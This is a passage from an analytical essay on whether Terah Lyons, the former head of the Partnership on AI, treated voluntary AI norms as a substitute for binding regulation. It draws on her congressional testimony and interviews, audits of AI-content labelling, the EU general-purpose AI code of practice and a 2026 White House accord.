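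The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic disputed MSI Integrity's verdict, arguing in a published response that it was too early to give up on such initiatives. But Access Now's experience closely matches MSI Integrity's findings that civil society groups usually need corporate support to pass major reforms, and that slow procedures use up their limited resources.

### What happened to the later guidance

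In her departure letter of January 2021, Lyons wrote that the Partnership had "influenced positive outcomes" in the public, private and social sectors, but she gave no examples. In his half of the statement, Eric Horvitz, the board chair, listed a database of AI incidents, a framework for workers' wellbeing, research on labels for manipulated media and the projects described above. These are real products that others could use, but he named no company decision that the Partnership had changed.

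There is more evidence from the years after Lyons left, although it concerns guidance she did not oversee. In February 2023 the Partnership launched a framework for synthetic media (media generated or altered by AI). Its supporters include OpenAI, TikTok, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Meedan, a technology nonprofit that also signed up. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* explains that the Partnership required 18 supporters to submit a case study on how they had applied the framework. The Partnership is not known to have asked as much of companies under Lyons, but the companies were reporting on their own conduct. Meta, for example, reported replacing its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after creators complained that small edits had triggered the original label.

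Platforms have done less well in outside tests. In October 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

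Four of the five platforms, all but Pinterest, belong to supporters of the framework. The companies had also made their own public promises to label AI content, so the audits do not isolate the effect of the Partnership's advice. Some of the gaps may be deliberate, since Google argued in Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure* that a simple AI label can make it harder for users to judge what to trust. But that does not explain why companies miss so much content they have promised to label. Claire Leibowicz, who leads the Partnership's work on media, responded to the first audit by calling for "rigorous verification" and warning companies not to use complexity "as a shield for inaction".

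The Partnership has also begun checking whether AI developers follow its 2023 guidance on releasing large general-purpose models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 developers, seven of which are on the Partnership's 2025 member list. It found that the leaders had made significant progress in sharing information on how people use their models, but the rest of the field often lagged. Nobody outside the companies knows how common serious incidents and other harms are. The results do not separate Partners from other developers, so they cannot show whether membership makes a difference. In the previous year's edition, the Partnership named misaligned incentives as one reason developers disclose so little and recommended that policymakers look at where rules were needed.

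## Did she see voluntary norms as a substitute for binding regulation?

Nothing Lyons has said in public suggests that she saw voluntary norms as a substitute for binding regulation. She told Congress in 2018 that policy was part of the answer, and a year later she said there was still time to regulate AI. But she did not name a law she wanted on either occasion, and she gave no test for deciding when voluntary norms were no longer enough and legislators should step in.

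### What the White House concluded in 2016

In the official report from the 2016 White House initiative, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that the general consensus among the people and organisations that had sent in comments was that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time". The Council did not adopt this view as its own finding. The footnote cites the joint post by Felten and Lyons, so Lyons had helped to summarise what the commenters thought, which is weak evidence that she agreed with them.

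The commenters wanted agencies to adapt existing rules instead, and the Council gave similar advice. It advised officials to start from the rules they had, weigh the risks that AI reduces against those it adds, and look for ways to cut compliance costs without making products less safe or markets less fair. The Council also thought agencies needed their own technical experts, including at senior level, to regulate AI effectively.

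One of its main examples was drones, which Lyons knew well from leading the White House's work on bringing them into US airspace. A Federal Aviation Administration rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed widespread non-recreational flights by drones weighing under 55 pounds. Operators needed a licence, had to keep the drone in sight, and could fly only by day, no higher than 400 feet and never over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as evidence showed how to do so safely. Such a rule is binding from the first day, but industry's experience helps to decide what the next version allows. Having worked on drones, Lyons probably did not see law and industry practice as competing approaches.

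### Shapiro, Clark and Lyons before Congress

At the April 2018 hearing, Lyons testified alongside two witnesses who were much more willing to discuss how far the law should go. Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association called private-sector leadership with "light touch regulation" part of a winning formula. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform transcript, he also attacked the GDPR, the EU data protection law that was about to take effect. He predicted that it would hurt American and European companies and cause deaths by stopping hospitals from sharing records.

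Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, argued for norms, by which he meant a global sense of what is right and wrong to do with AI. He thought existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient" because the technology was developing too quickly. He told one congressman that export controls would not work either, since AI runs on consumer hardware and uses maths that people can learn in high school. He was confident in norms because the AI community had already used them to address its own problems with diversity and bias, without specific regulations. This comes close to treating norms as a replacement for law, but even Clark wanted the government to measure AI's progress so that it could make appropriate regulations before harm occurred.

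Lyons did not say whether she saw voluntary norms as a substitute for binding regulation. When Robin Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how well AI could stop crime online, Ben Buchanan of Harvard warned that technology would not replace policy. Lyons agreed and said that "policy is certainly part of the answer", along with technology and further research. She also said the Partnership might produce policy recommendations, as well as standards, best practices and codes of conduct.

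Lyons was much vaguer about what legislators should do. When the chairman, Will Hurd, ended the hearing by asking each witness what they wanted from Congress, she asked for more conversations like it and more exchange of knowledge between the people working on technology and those governing it. In her written testimony for the hearing, she asked Congress to support "diverse and nuanced conversations" and took no position for or against new law.

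The subcommittee's report, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), recommended checking whether existing rules already covered a risk before changing or adding to them. The White House had given almost exactly the same advice two years earlier.

### The question about safe harbours

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, came closest to getting a view on regulation out of Lyons. He asked where Congress should create safe harbours, which limit the liability of companies that follow best practices. He later cited a man who lost a limb on a lathe made in 1932 and sued the manufacturer about 50 years afterwards. Issa said legislators had to step in so that nobody could hold the manufacturer to modern standards.

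Shapiro said some safe harbours would be welcome, though difficult to write where privacy was involved. When Issa asked whether anyone disagreed, Lyons said she had no comments on safe harbours specifically. But she thought best practices were important, because people had come to see the need to determine "what these guardrails should be, to a certain extent". She said this work "can't really be undertaken without the policy community as well as other stakeholders".

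A safe harbour could have made the Partnership far more powerful, because companies would have gained legal protection by following the right best practices, and the Partnership's business was writing best practices. Lyons had an opening to ask for one but did not. She may simply have been cautious because the Partnership had no agreed position on safe harbours. That afternoon she also told the subcommittee that it had no position on how soon more general AI would arrive or on whether authorities should use algorithms to predict crime.

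Buchanan did answer, saying he would support safe harbours for practices that really protect privacy and improve security, but that companies were a long way from such practices. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform transcript, he warned that people might agree on practices "not, in fact, anywhere near best practices" and think their work was done. If companies agreed only to what they already do, a safe harbour would give them a legal reason to do no more.

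### "Not too late… yet"

Lyons said more about governments in two interviews the following year. In June 2019 Farrar reminded her of Elon Musk's comparison between AI and seat belts, which the US government took ten years to require while road deaths kept rising, and asked whether it was already too late to regulate AI effectively. Lyons said "it's not too late… yet", but that it might be in some contexts, because people were already using AI in ways that harmed populations at risk. She wanted governments to bring more technical and multidisciplinary expertise into their decisions, and said it was critical to involve traditionally underrepresented communities.

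A couple of months later, VentureBeat asked what part the federal government should play in setting AI standards. Lyons said the Partnership had submitted formal comments on the subject, and that a lot of work remained "to provide a basis of knowledge for thoughtful standards". She thought almost no government was ready to make AI policy well, and that more contact between technologists and policymakers would help. She thought this contact would also benefit the technology sector, because the rules would reflect what was happening in the field.

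### Preparation, complement or replacement?

Voluntary norms could prepare for law by building knowledge that legislators lack, complement it by covering what it does not, or replace it.

Lyons's statements suggest that she saw voluntary norms as preparation for binding regulation and as a complement to it. She described preparation when she told VentureBeat that standards need a basis of knowledge, and when she offered the Partnership to Congress as a resource. In her answer to Kelly, she treated policy as only one part of a solution. She also told VentureBeat that she hoped the Partnership's collaborations would influence AI through corporate practice or public policymaking. Complement is probably the better description overall, because she never suggested that the Partnership's work would be finished once governments had passed laws. She did not describe norms as a replacement for regulation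 in any of these statements.

Norms can still replace law without anyone intending it. If governments are not ready to regulate, voluntary norms may be the only rules that apply until they are, and nobody knows how long that will take. A company opposed to regulation could accept everything Lyons said in 2019 and argue every year that governments still were not ready. She offered no deadline or threshold that would rule out that argument. Access Now, which wanted the law to forbid some uses of AI outright, had good reason to be impatient with her position.

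### Whose expertise?

Many of the leading experts on advanced AI work for the companies that sell it. If governments consult technologists to make up for their own lack of expertise, they give industry a chance to shape the law. Lyons's point that better-informed rules benefit the technology sector is unlikely to reassure anyone who worries about this.

The day before the 2018 exchange, the tax authority's computers had failed on the deadline for filing returns. Issa asked whether industry would work out best practices itself or whether the people responsible for that system should determine them. He was using government's weak technical capacity as a reason to let industry set the standards, while Lyons saw it as a reason to strengthen government.

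Lobbyists can more easily mislead legislators who don't understand the technology, so keeping industry out would not solve the problem. A body like the Partnership could also give better advice than the companies alone, because civil society groups would hear the companies' technical claims and could challenge them. But those groups would need enough staff and expertise to do that, and Lyons thought they were badly under-resourced.

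The 2016 report contains a stronger safeguard. In it, the National Science and Technology Council recommended that agencies hire experts directly and borrow them through staff exchanges. A regulator with its own engineers can talk to companies and still check what they say. The exchange programme the report gave as an example covers universities, state and local governments and federally funded research centres, among others, but the report did not list companies among the participants. Lyons came close to this position when she told Farrar that governments needed more expertise in their own decision-making.

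### Speaking for a bank

Since joining JPMorgan Chase, Lyons has made her clearest statement on regulation in a December 2025 interview for the Financial Services Forum newsletter. The interview was mostly about how the bank uses AI, but she also called for clear guardrails and a pro-innovation approach. She said the bank recognised and adhered to existing rules and that its goal was "to avoid a fragmented framework that could hinder innovation".

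In 2016 the White House had also advised starting from existing rules. For a bank those rules are extensive and enforceable, so this was hardly a call for self-regulation. Lyons had used the word "guardrails" in 2018 as well, when she said that policymakers and other stakeholders had to help determine them. In 2025 she did not say who should. She had raised the needs of underrepresented people or civil society groups in both of her 2019 interviews. Neither comes up in the newsletter, where she described the aim of responsible deployment as better outcomes for customers and a growing economy.

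This does not show that she had changed her mind, because setting out the bank's position is part of her job. She was also not asked about civil society in the newsletter. She had testified for the Partnership in 2018, so the comparison mostly shows that a bank and a multistakeholder nonprofit want different things from AI policy. The one opinion she clearly called her own, that governments lack technical capacity, does not come up in 2025.

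Her other public appearances since 2024 add little. She was due to discuss AI in finance with Lisa Rice, the head of a civil rights group, in April 2025. The programme entry, National Fair Housing Alliance's *Navigating AI in Finance* (2025), lists the effectiveness of regulatory oversight as a topic but does not record Lyons's view of it.

### The EU code and the White House accord

Two recent agreements contain voluntary norms, one backed by a law and the other not. Lyons is not known to have commented on either.

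The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out ways to meet those duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the Act either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it by other adequate means.

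President Trump called the White House accord of 29 September 2026 "morally binding", but Kanchwala explained in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) that it creates no legally binding rules. The text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and best practices.

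| | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 13 independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others | President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it |
| What a public authority can enforce | The duties in the AI Act, with fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing in the accord itself |
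| Who checks the companies | The European Commission | The companies' own staff and directors, and outside auditors or evaluators |
| Role of civil society | Contributing to the drafting | None in the reported terms |

The EU code is much closer to what Lyons described to Congress. Policymakers, companies and civil society took part, and the code complements a law. It also resembles the safe harbour that Issa had in mind, although it gives companies less protection, because signing does not make them immune from penalties. The Act partly addresses Buchanan's worry, because the Commission has to assess whether the code is adequate and can impose common rules if it is not.

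Civil society had a weaker place in the process than one might assume from the number of participants. Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office may invite model providers to participate in drawing up codes, while civil society organisations "may support the process". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the big model providers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Lyons's Partnership gave nonprofits a stronger formal position, with half the board seats and a co-chair in every working group, but the Partnership had no legal backing.

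The accord does not meet the condition Lyons set in 2018, because it involves companies and policymakers but not the "other stakeholders" she thought necessary. An outside auditor may be independent of the company's management, but it does not represent the people AI affects. Three weeks before the accord, advocacy groups urged Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the framework for a separate federal scheme for reviewing advanced AI systems, and to develop it transparently.

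The signatories left open the possibility that the accord would lead to law, writing that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the goal as achieved. The reported terms include no penalty for a company that fails to keep its commitments. For now the accord is taking the place of a law, and Lyons never argued that voluntary norms should do that.

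Meta's choices show how much this difference can matter to a company. It declined to sign the EU code in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but it signed the White House accord the following year. Meta may have had several reasons, and one company's choices do not prove a general rule. But it must still meet the Act's duties in Europe even though it did not sign the code, whereas it could leave the accord without breaking any rule the accord created.
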